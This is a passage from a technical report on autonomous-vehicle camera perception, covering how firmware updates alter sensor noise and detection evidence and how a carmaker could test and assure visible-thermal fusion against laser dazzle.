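If the pixels are independent, *ρ* is zero and the variance is a hundredth of a single pixel's. A correlation of 0.05 makes the variance 5.95 times as large and the standard deviation 2.44 times as large. If engineers set the threshold at three standard deviations assuming independence, it is actually at 1.23, so the alarm fires falsely in about 22% of frames.

A correlation of 0.05 is realistic, since the 3 by 3 denoiser produces an average correlation of about 0.065 between the pixels of a 10 by 10 block. The denoiser cuts each pixel's noise to a third, but it reduces the noise of the block's average by only about 9%. An engineer who measured only individual pixels after the update would wrongly conclude that the alarm could safely have a much tighter threshold.

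### One setting in a thermal camera

Equalization can change the pedestrian's contrast even when the sensor's noise stays the same. Cameras such as the automotive FLIR Tau2 need a fixed plateau limit, which Bhupathiraju and colleagues say is typically between 1,000 and 4,095. They counted the images in three thermal datasets whose histogram peaks were all below the limit, because such scenes are vulnerable to the even division that makes a pedestrian fade.

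| Dataset | Open to even division at a limit of 2,500 | At a limit of 3,500 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR | 19% | 32% | 13 points |
| ASL | 35% | 56% | 21 points |
| LTIR | 61% | 70% | 9 points |

Raising this number would therefore expose about two-thirds more of the FLIR driving scenes to the weakness that the heat-lamp attacks exploited. The claim that an update could raise it is an inference, because Bhupathiraju and colleagues compared limits on stored images and did not test a firmware update. The percentages are also shares of scenes in which even division could occur, and do not measure how often a detector missed someone.

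The direction of the effect needs checking on each camera. In the textbook method, each raw value receives shades in proportion to its count or the limit, whichever is smaller. A limit above every peak therefore produces full equalization, and a very low limit brings the result close to an even division. Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe the opposite, and used a high limit in their road tests to make the FLIR Boson divide its range evenly. The camera may implement the method differently. Either way, evidence collected at one limit may not apply at another.

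### What studies of image processing have found

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) report an early measurement of how much processing matters. They photographed the same on-screen pictures with five phones, then ran the same classifier on every photograph. They called a picture unstable if the classifier labelled it correctly from at least one phone and clearly wrongly from at least one other. Accuracy was similar across the phones, at 59% to 64%, but about 14% to 17% of the pictures were unstable.

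To isolate the effect of the image signal processor, the researchers converted the same raw photographs with ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop, as stand-ins for two processors. The classifier was right on 54.75% of the ImageMagick versions and 49.96% of the Photoshop versions, and for 14.11% of the photographs it was right on only one version. These figures imply that switching from ImageMagick to Photoshop introduced errors on about 9.5% of the photographs and corrected errors on about 4.7%. The 4.8-point drop in accuracy is therefore only about half the rate of new errors.

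Overall accuracy can stay the same despite new errors if other errors are corrected. When Cidon and colleagues saved the photographs at three levels of JPEG compression, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, yet 7.6% of the photographs were unstable. The car could become more dangerous with no change in accuracy if its classifier began to misclassify pedestrians and stopped misclassifying parked cars.

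The study is now mainly of historical interest. It used a small classifier and photographs of bottles and bags, and two unrelated programs probably differ more than two versions of the same firmware do. Its counting method is still useful for comparing any old version with a new one.

In *ISP4ML*, Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues (2019) measured which processing steps help a classifier. They turned standard photographs into simulated raw images with photon and read noise, merged three exposures, and trained classifiers on the output of different processing chains. Tone mapping raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 points. Denoising raised it by less than 0.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. On 4,000 real raw photographs, tone mapping raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

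Because the researchers trained a new classifier for each chain, these figures show how much a step helps a network trained with it. A classifier already installed in a car would not be retrained after the change and could lose more accuracy. In a test closer to that situation, the researchers trained a classifier on images from one simulated sensor and tested it on images from another. Without processing, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 31.7%, but with processing tuned to each sensor it fell by only 4.3 points. Good firmware can therefore also preserve evidence by making images from a new sensor resemble those from the old one.

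In recent studies, the effect depended on the change and the scene. *POS-ISP* (2026) describes software that chooses processing settings for each image to help a detector. When the researchers processed dark images with settings chosen for normally lit ones, the detector did worse. In *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025), by contrast, a default processor and one that only filled in the missing colours gave detection scores within one point of each other. *PaniCar* (2025), which studies how emergency lights disturb detectors, found that a higher ISO setting steadied a detector's confidence score for a car. Higher ISO usually means more visible noise, so more noise doesn't always make recognition worse.

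Kühr and colleagues dazzled a Raspberry Pi camera with a laser. A detector missed a stop sign in the image when exposure merging was off, but found it with a confidence of 0.99 when merging was on, almost the same as without the laser. It also mistook a building for a train in both dazzled images, so merging did not remove every error. The test used only one scene and one camera, so it shows that a setting can matter but not how often. A firmware update that switched merging off might remove this protection, while one that switched it on might expose the camera to the flashing-light attack that Domeke and colleagues later tested.

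None of these studies compares a camera before and after a real firmware update, so they don't show how often vehicle updates change recognition. There is a partial parallel in medicine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms and then on 9,266 cases at 12 working sites. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold had to be recalibrated. The cause may have had nothing to do with firmware, but the car's alarm would need the same recalibration.

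### Which guarantees survive an update

An update affects each kind of evidence differently, depending on what that evidence assumes about the images.

| Evidence | What still holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Road or laboratory trials | The record of how the old version performed | Enough trials to support a claim about the new version |
| Randomized smoothing | The theorem | The vote, on images from the new version |
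| Bounded visible score | The protection against any visible image | If the thermal firmware changed, the count of images with a large enough thermal lead |
| Limit on the number of changed pixels | The theorem | The vote, and the count of processed pixels that one raw pixel can affect |
| Verification with a learned noise model | The reasoning from the model to safety | The fit of the model and, if it has changed, the verification |

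Randomized smoothing adds its noise in software, after the camera has produced the image, so its theorem doesn't depend on the sensor's noise. A firmware change can still shrink the certificates if it lowers the winning class's share of the vote. With added noise of 0.5, a 99.9% vote for "pedestrian" gave a radius of about 1.5. If the vote falls to 95% on images from the new firmware, the radius falls to about 0.8.

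The radius is also measured in processed pixel values. If a new tone curve doubles the contrast, the same stray light makes a disturbance twice as large, and an unchanged radius covers only half as much light. Firmware can also weaken a certificate that limits the number of changed pixels. After a 3 by 3 denoiser, one altered raw pixel affects nine processed ones, so a certificate for 35 changed pixels would cover only three isolated raw pixels.

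A proof that assumes a distribution for the sensor's own noise may no longer apply after the change. Suppose the proof assumes independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of at most 30. The shorter exposure raises the standard deviation from 24 to 36, which exceeds the limit. The denoiser makes the noise no longer independent, and a strongly nonlinear tone curve can distort the bell shape. A limit of 40 would have covered the increase in standard deviation, so designers can leave room for updates, but a wider range of noise is harder to verify.

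### Checking an update before release

With raw recordings, engineers can run the old and new processing on the same scenes. As well as comparing average scores, they can count the pedestrians that the old version finds and the new one misses. This regression test should include dazzled scenes. It should also include pedestrians whom the old version only just detected, because most of the unstable pictures in the phone study had low confidence.

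Replaying raw recordings can't test a new exposure time or gain, because both take effect before the camera saves the data. Even "raw" data may already have been processed. Cidon and colleagues warn of this for phones, and Kühr and colleagues describe manufacturer-specific steps on the sensor chip itself. Engineers therefore also need new recordings, including repeated ones with the old firmware for comparison, because labels can change even when the firmware doesn't. In Cidon and colleagues' study, a phone that wasn't moved took two photographs about a second apart, and one was labelled "bubble" and the other "water bottle".

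Measuring the noise before and after the update takes little time. For the visible camera, engineers can record pairs of frames of an evenly lit surface at several brightness levels. Subtracting one frame from the other removes the fixed pattern, and half the variance of the difference is *σ*². A plot of *σ*² against the average recorded value should be a straight line with slope *G*, because photon noise contributes *G*² · *μ* to the variance and the recorded value is *G* · *μ*. A bend or a new slope means that the gain or processing has changed. Two hundred frames give the standard deviation of each pixel with a typical error of 5%, which is easily precise enough to detect a 50% rise.

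The engineers also have to measure the correlation between pixels and between frames, and the delay of each camera. For a thermal camera, they need a surface of even temperature and a recording longer than one correction cycle.

If the new images change the classifier's answers, retraining may need little data. Cidon and colleagues trained a classifier to treat two phones' versions of an object alike. With ten photographs of each kind of object from the second phone, instability was 4.22%, compared with 7.22% after ordinary retraining. Using raw images and one common converter for both phones reduced instability by only about a ninth.

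A staged release sends the update to a few cars first. This would quickly reveal a rise in false alarms from 0.27% to 4.55% of frames, but probably not a loss of protection against dazzle, because few of those cars would encounter a laser. The dazzle tests therefore have to come before the release.

All this depends on knowing which firmware version produced which evidence. *Handling change during operation*, Gadd's guidance from the University of York, lists internal settings and parameters alongside weather and lighting as sources of change in automated driving. A version record should therefore include settings such as the equalization limit, which can change without new code.

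### What the rules on vehicle updates require

UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force on 22 January 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), makes part of this control compulsory for approval under it. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, summarises its aim as keeping a vehicle's software compliant with its type approval, the official certification of that kind of vehicle. Manufacturers need a software update management system, a set of processes for controlling updates. The vehicle must carry out updates safely, inform the user and identify its software.

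Manufacturers can identify software with a code called an RXSWIN, which links it to the UN regulation that covers the system. A code for steering software, for example, begins with "RX79", after Regulation No. 79. UL, a testing and certification company, says the code should be unique to each software version in each vehicle type, and that the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails.

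It is less clear how these codes should apply to a camera with its own firmware. In May 2026, a UN task force was still discussing their use for components and separately approved units, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports that a new series of amendments may also require manufacturers to change their management systems.

The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. ISO's *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023) sets requirements for organisations and individual update projects, including how they assemble and deploy updates. It excludes the development of software for vehicle functions and prescribes no specific technology. It therefore gives a carmaker a process for managing a camera update, but sets no limit on image noise and includes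 no test of recognition under dazzle.

Functional-safety checks may not fill this gap. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* examines updates under ISO 26262, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. A new tone curve that works as intended is not a malfunction, even if it makes the classifier recognise fewer pedestrians. The carmaker has to set its own limits for noise, timing and lost detections, and needs the camera's supplier to report every change that could affect any of these, including those the supplier regards as improvements.

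## What tests and safeguards would justify relying on fusion?

A carmaker that wants to rely on fusion also has to decide how well the car must recognise people under dazzle. It can write a claim that is narrow enough to test, and use an assurance case to support it.

### A claim narrow enough to test

For the car at the crossing, an invented claim might be:

> In at least 99% of encounters under the following conditions, the car detects an adult or child ahead from at least 25 metres away and stops in time. The car is travelling at up to 40 km/h on a dry road, at dusk or night and between 0°C and 20°C. One continuous laser, between 450 and 650 nanometres, dazzles the visible camera at up to 10,000 times its saturation level, and the camera's exposure is at most 10 milliseconds. The car runs visible firmware 4.2, thermal firmware 2.7 and fusion model 9.

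The distance comes from a formula that Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*:

stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyres and road. At 40 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second and a friction of 0.75, the car travels 11.1 metres before it brakes and 8.5 metres while braking, or 19.6 metres in all. Detection at 25 metres leaves a margin of 5.4 metres. On a wet road with a friction of 0.25, the car would need 36.7 metres to stop and would hit her, so the claim is limited to a dry road.

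The 1% is an acceptance criterion, a term from ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. ISO (2022) gives accidents per kilometre and incidents per hour as examples. For an attack, a rate per encounter is more useful, because a spate of attacks could suddenly multiply the number of encounters.

The claim excludes cyclists, speed-limit signs, rain and infrared lasers. It also assumes that nothing is disturbing the thermal camera. For an attack on both cameras, the carmaker could make the weaker claim that the car raises an alarm and slows to 20 km/h within three seconds.

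### Listing what could go wrong

*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, by Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, describes CV-HAZOP, a systematic method for finding hazards to computer vision. Experts divide a system into locations, such as light sources, objects and optics, and list the parameters of each, such as intensity or transparency. They combine each parameter with guide words like "more", "less" and "where else", then work out what each combination could mean and what harm could follow.

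Zendel and colleagues extended the method to LiDAR. Five experts identified 136 hazards, each linked to an existing one for stereo cameras. Entry 125 combines "light sources", "more" and "intensity". The bright source overexposes the lit object in a camera image, and it saturates a LiDAR sensor so that the signal is lost.

The same procedure can find hazards for a visible-thermal pair. For example, combining "object", "more" and "transparency" might lead an engineer to think of a pedestrian behind the glass of a bus shelter. Because glass blocks LWIR, only the visible camera can record her, and dazzling that camera leaves no usable image of her.

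Zendel and colleagues searched about 41,000 daytime frames from A2D2, a public driving dataset, for hazards that affect two sensors at once. Software flagged frames with a suspected camera problem, and people checked the matching LiDAR data. Only four of the 2,690 frames with real overexposure had severely damaged LiDAR data, compared with 181 of the 623 frames with particles such as spray or fog. Weather was a much more common cause of joint failure than bright light, although neighbouring frames from one wet drive are not independent evidence. Thermal cameras have different weaknesses from LiDAR, so the carmaker would need to repeat the search with thermal data.

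The LiDAR analysis covers regular operation but not attacks. For each hazard, the carmaker should also ask whether someone could cause it deliberately, and whether they could do so in both cameras at once.

### What would defeat each part of the claim

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that adds defeaters, or findings that would undermine a claim, to an assurance case. The method aims for enough confidence in a claim that no credible new information would overturn it, which is very hard to reach when attackers keep inventing new attacks. Listing defeaters is still useful because engineers must decide before testing which results would count against their claims.

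| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The stated lasers do not affect the thermal image | Laboratory measurements across the band, with the production lens and window | A repeatable change in the thermal image when the laser is on |
| The thermal detector finds pedestrians at 25 metres | Runs across the stated temperatures, clothing and backgrounds | Misses concentrated in one condition, such as warm ground |
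| A dazzled visible image does not overturn a correct thermal detection | Fused and thermal-only results on the same runs, or a proof with a bounded visible score | Pedestrians whom the thermal detector finds and the fused one misses |
| The car notices when both images are unreliable | Alarm tests with both cameras disturbed, and long drives without an attack | A disturbance that hides her without raising the alarm |
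| The fallback is safe | Tests of the whole car, including traffic behind it | A collision caused by unnecessary braking |
| The evidence applies to the installed software | A version record and the checks required after an update | A camera setting that changed without new tests |

### Four sets of runs, twelve results

Testing only the fused system against a laser cannot show why it passed. The laser may have been too weak to matter, or the fused detector may have done worse than the thermal camera would have alone. The carmaker therefore needs results for three detectors under four conditions.

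| Condition | Visible alone | Thermal alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Baseline | Baseline | Benefit of fusion in ordinary driving |
| Visible camera dazzled | Should get worse; otherwise the dazzle was too weak | Should match its baseline; otherwise laser light may be getting in | Main test of the claim |
| Thermal camera disturbed | Should match its baseline | Should get worse; otherwise the disturbance was too weak | Whether a good visible image can compensate |
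| Both disturbed | Should match the dazzled result | Should match the thermally disturbed result | Test of the alarm and fallback |

All three detectors can process the same recordings, so four sets of runs can produce all twelve results. The single-camera detectors should be trained separately, because a fused network given a blank image may do worse than one designed for a single camera. Each set also needs runs without a pedestrian, to measure unnecessary braking. In the dazzled runs, a heated mannequin should replace the pedestrian, since the laser could injure a person's eyes and the car might not stop.

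Testing two detectors on the same recordings also allows a more sensitive comparison, which counts only the runs where their results differ. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, compared their camera-tampering alarm with a simpler one on 320 video sequences. Only their alarm was right on 81 sequences, and only the simpler one was right on 46. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 400 tests. Yet the difference in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was too small to distinguish from zero. For the car, the equivalent test would count the pedestrians that only the thermal detector found and those that only the fused detector found.

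### Checking the simulation in a laboratory

Simulation can cover thousands of backgrounds and spot positions that would be slow or dangerous to test on a road. But its results are only as reliable as its model of the camera, as the restoration network trained without lens reflections showed.

Engineers can measure how the production camera responds to the laser in a laboratory that contains the beam, so that no one is exposed to it. They should use some of the measurements to build the simulation and keep the rest to check it. The check should compare the detector's output as well as the size of the white patch, because the detector can give different labels to two images that look alike to a person.

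*Validating Sensors*, a teaching page by rahulrazdan, recommends validating the simulator itself. Engineers record real runs, recreate them in simulation and compare when the detector first picks up an object in each. Suppose the simulated detector finds the mannequin up to 8 metres earlier than the real one. A simulated detection at 25 metres could then mean a real one at 17, too late to stop from 40 km/h. The carmaker would therefore have to require detection at 33 metres or more in simulation, and the 8-metre allowance would be reliable only in conditions similar to those of the paired runs.

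Vassilev and colleagues also relied mainly on simulation to study how weather and partly hidden signs affect detectors, and used a test vehicle for a qualitative check. Such a check can confirm that fog makes detection harder, but it can't establish how many metres to allow for.

### Why whole runs matter

Suppose the fused detector finds the pedestrian in 285 of 300 frames during a ten-second approach. If the 15 misses are scattered, software that tracks her from frame to frame can fill the gaps. If they are consecutive, starting at the 25-metre mark, the car travels 5.6 metres before it detects her, slightly more than the entire margin, and hits her. The detection rate is 95% in both cases, so that figure alone does not show whether the car would stop in time.

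Each run should therefore count as one trial, and the car passes if it detects her early enough and stops. Vassilev and colleagues use a similar criterion for stop signs. They check whether the average confidence of several detectors is high enough while the car is still beyond its stopping distance. Whole runs also include effects that single frames miss, such as the camera adjusting its exposure or a dark patch remaining in the thermal image after a heat source has gone.

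### How many runs are enough?

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

With 300 runs and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, just low enough to support the claim. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

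A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The carmaker can allow for failures by planning a larger test, since 473 runs with one failure, or 628 with two, still support a bound of 1%. It has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding runs after each failure until the result looks acceptable would make the 95% confidence level misleading.

The system's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, compared with 74% at a rate of 0.1%.

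The bound applies to the whole mix of test conditions. If only 30 of the 300 runs use a child-sized mannequin, the bound for children alone is 9.5%, so a 1% bound for children needs about 300 runs with that mannequin.

Runs on the same evening share weather, background and calibration. Suppose the carmaker does ten runs on each of 30 evenings, and the outcomes within an evening have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 runs then carry about as much information as

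300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107

independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2.8%. A test without failures can't reveal this correlation, because every outcome is the same. It's therefore safer to spread the runs over many days, places and cars than to estimate a correction afterwards.

### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

The calculation assumes that the runs are random draws from the conditions in the claim. If the car always fails in a small group of conditions that makes up 0.2% of the total, there is a 55% chance that 300 random runs include none of them.

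An attacker who buys the same model of car can keep testing attacks on it. Choosing attacks at random would produce a failure after about 500 tries on average, and a computer search might be much faster. The attacker can then repeat the failure at will.

The carmaker therefore needs a separate search for the worst case. *Validating Sensors* describes falsification, an automated search for conditions that break a stated safety rule. Engineers could search in the validated simulation and repeat the worst cases in the laboratory, with some testers who know how the alarms and defences work. If a search finds nothing, the assurance case should record how long it lasted and what the searchers knew, but it can't express the result as a percentage. The proof with a bounded visible score is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search, as long as its assumptions about the thermal image hold.

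### Alarms and agreement checks

The car will also meet conditions on the road that the claim does not cover, so it needs to detect when a camera has become unreliable, whatever the cause.

The simplest alarm counts saturated pixels in each part of the raw image, but bright skies and headlights also saturate pixels. An alarm that fired on every overexposed frame Zendel and colleagues found in the A2D2 dataset would fire on about 6.6% of the dataset's frames. A useful alarm would therefore also check whether the saturated area covers the road and how suddenly it appeared.

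Three recent studies report measured rates for other kinds of alarm. In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) aimed a laser at the depth camera of a small self-driving test car. Ma and colleagues tested alarms for covered lenses and sudden changes of scene. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied radio interference.

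| Alarm and test | Disturbances detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, full dataset | 89.4% of samples | About 22% of normal samples |
| Same alarm, one subset with a tuned threshold | 100% of samples | 4.0% of normal samples |
| Ma and colleagues, stress test | 92.5% of sequences | 2.5% of sequences |
| Zhang and colleagues, best result | 97.3% of frames | 2.7% of frames |

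Only the first study used a laser. Its false-alarm rate of 22% follows from the reported precision and recall. The better result in the second row is doubtful because the researchers chose the threshold and measured the result on the same subset of data. Attack samples also made up 78% of that subset, although the stated method should have produced about half.

Even the 80% precision on the full dataset would not hold on the road, because about half of the samples came from attacks. If one sample in 10,000 were dazzled, only about one alarm in 2,400 would be genuine.

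The alarm by Ma and colleagues could miss the dazzle that matters most, a small spot that could completely hide a pedestrian. It reacts to a loss of texture only if the average brightness also changes by more than 20 levels, and to a sudden change of scene only if the average changes by more than 80. A white spot that covers 3.4% of the picture and raises those pixels from 90 to 255 changes the average by less than 6. On public videos of covered cameras, the alarm detected 66.7% of the cases it was designed for but only 1.6% of the others.

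The software compares new frames with a reference made only from frames that raised no alarm, so a long disturbance can't become part of the reference. This would suit a dazzle alarm well. Ma and colleagues also warn that two settings can conflict. If the software ignores rapid brightness changes at a lower threshold than the one for its scene alarm, that alarm can never fire. A carmaker that suppressed alarms from passing headlights could accidentally disable its laser alarm in the same way.

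Zhang and colleagues' alarm monitors pixels that a cover shields from light. Laser light should not affect these pixels, so the alarm can't replace a saturation alarm, but it could help distinguish optical from electrical interference. A false-alarm rate of 2.7% per frame is high for a car. At 30 independent frames a second, the chance of at least one false alarm each second would be 56%. Requiring three alarms in a row would help only if the causes of false alarms didn't last for several frames.

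The car can also check whether the cameras agree. Zhou and colleagues recommend such checks, together with a way to continue safely after a sensor fails, but leave testing to future work. If the thermal camera detects a pedestrian where the visible image is saturated, the car should brake, because the visible camera could not have confirmed the detection. If the visible image is clear and shows nobody, the car might slow and use the next few frames to decide. Agreement that the road is empty adds no evidence where the visible image is saturated, because the visible detector would probably report nobody there anyway. The check should therefore compare only areas where both images are usable. It would still miss an attack that misleads both cameras in the same way, as the printed clothes did.

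### Slowing down, handing over and false alarms

Slowing makes a shorter detection range acceptable. At 20 km/h, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 7.7 metres, instead of 19.6 metres at 40 km/h, so a thermal detector that works only to 10 metres is still useful. But a car that slows steadily from 40 to 20 km/h over three seconds travels 25 metres in that time, and the fallback gives little protection to a pedestrian within that distance. The weaker claim for attacks on both cameras therefore mainly covers people further ahead.

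Handing control to a driver is even less suited to an immediate danger. Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of up to 8 seconds when an automated system disengages. At 40 km/h, the car would travel 89 metres in 8 seconds. A visible laser might also dazzle the driver.

Tsai and colleagues tested an automatic fallback, but only against tampering with the recognition software. Their car detected the change within 0.03 seconds, restored the trusted version and later stopped correctly at a stop sign. The same method can't restore a view that a laser has blocked.

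An attacker may use dazzle to make the car brake unnecessarily. If every dazzle alarm stops the car, anyone with a suitable laser can stop it on an empty road, block a junction or make it brake in front of a lorry, even when the alarm is correct. Slowing gradually gives the attacker less influence than an emergency stop, but it also gives a real pedestrian less protection. The claim therefore needs a second limit, on unnecessary braking, and the test runs without a pedestrian have to include dazzle.

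Showing that false alarms are rare takes many hours of ordinary driving. Ma and colleagues recorded none in 9.09 camera-hours, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.33 an hour. At that rate, a car driven for an hour a day would have about 120 false alarms a year. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

### What the standards require

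ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) provides much of the structure for these tests and safeguards. It gives a framework for arguing that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk from inadequate specification or performance. It covers design, testing and operation where safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms. It includes tests of known and unknown scenarios, restrictions on a function and handing over authority.

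However, ISO 21448 excludes "cybersecurity threats". A table in ISO's introduction assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, but keeps weather and foreseeable misuse by other road users within ISO 21448. Glare from low sun clearly falls under ISO 21448 and a planned laser attack probably falls under ISO/SAE 21434, but a child playing with a laser pointer is harder to place.

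ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that can support a convincing safety claim. It covers assurance arguments, quantitative targets, virtual and physical testing, and re-evaluation during operation. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a system with complex sensors also needs ISO 21448. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 sets objectives but does not specify how to verify them, so the carmaker still has to design tests like the twelve comparisons above.

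ISO/SAE 21434 sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in vehicles, including their components and interfaces, from concept to decommissioning (ISO/SAE, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021). BSI's *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* (2021) aims, among other things, to keep up with "evolving attack methods". The standard prescribes no particular technology (SAE International, *Road Vehicles*, 2021). A camera lens could reasonably count as an interface, but whether the analysis covers laser dazzle depends on the engineers who list the threats.

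UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, centres on a safety case, so the claim, evidence and defeaters above would fit its approach. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on developing a vehicle and its safety argument together, cites the 2023 edition.

The public summaries of ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434 don't mention deliberate optical interference with a camera. Safety and security teams could therefore each expect the other to handle dazzle, leaving it out of both analyses. Listing it in both, with one person responsible for the combined result, would close that gap. ISO marks ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, so future editions could make the responsibility explicit.
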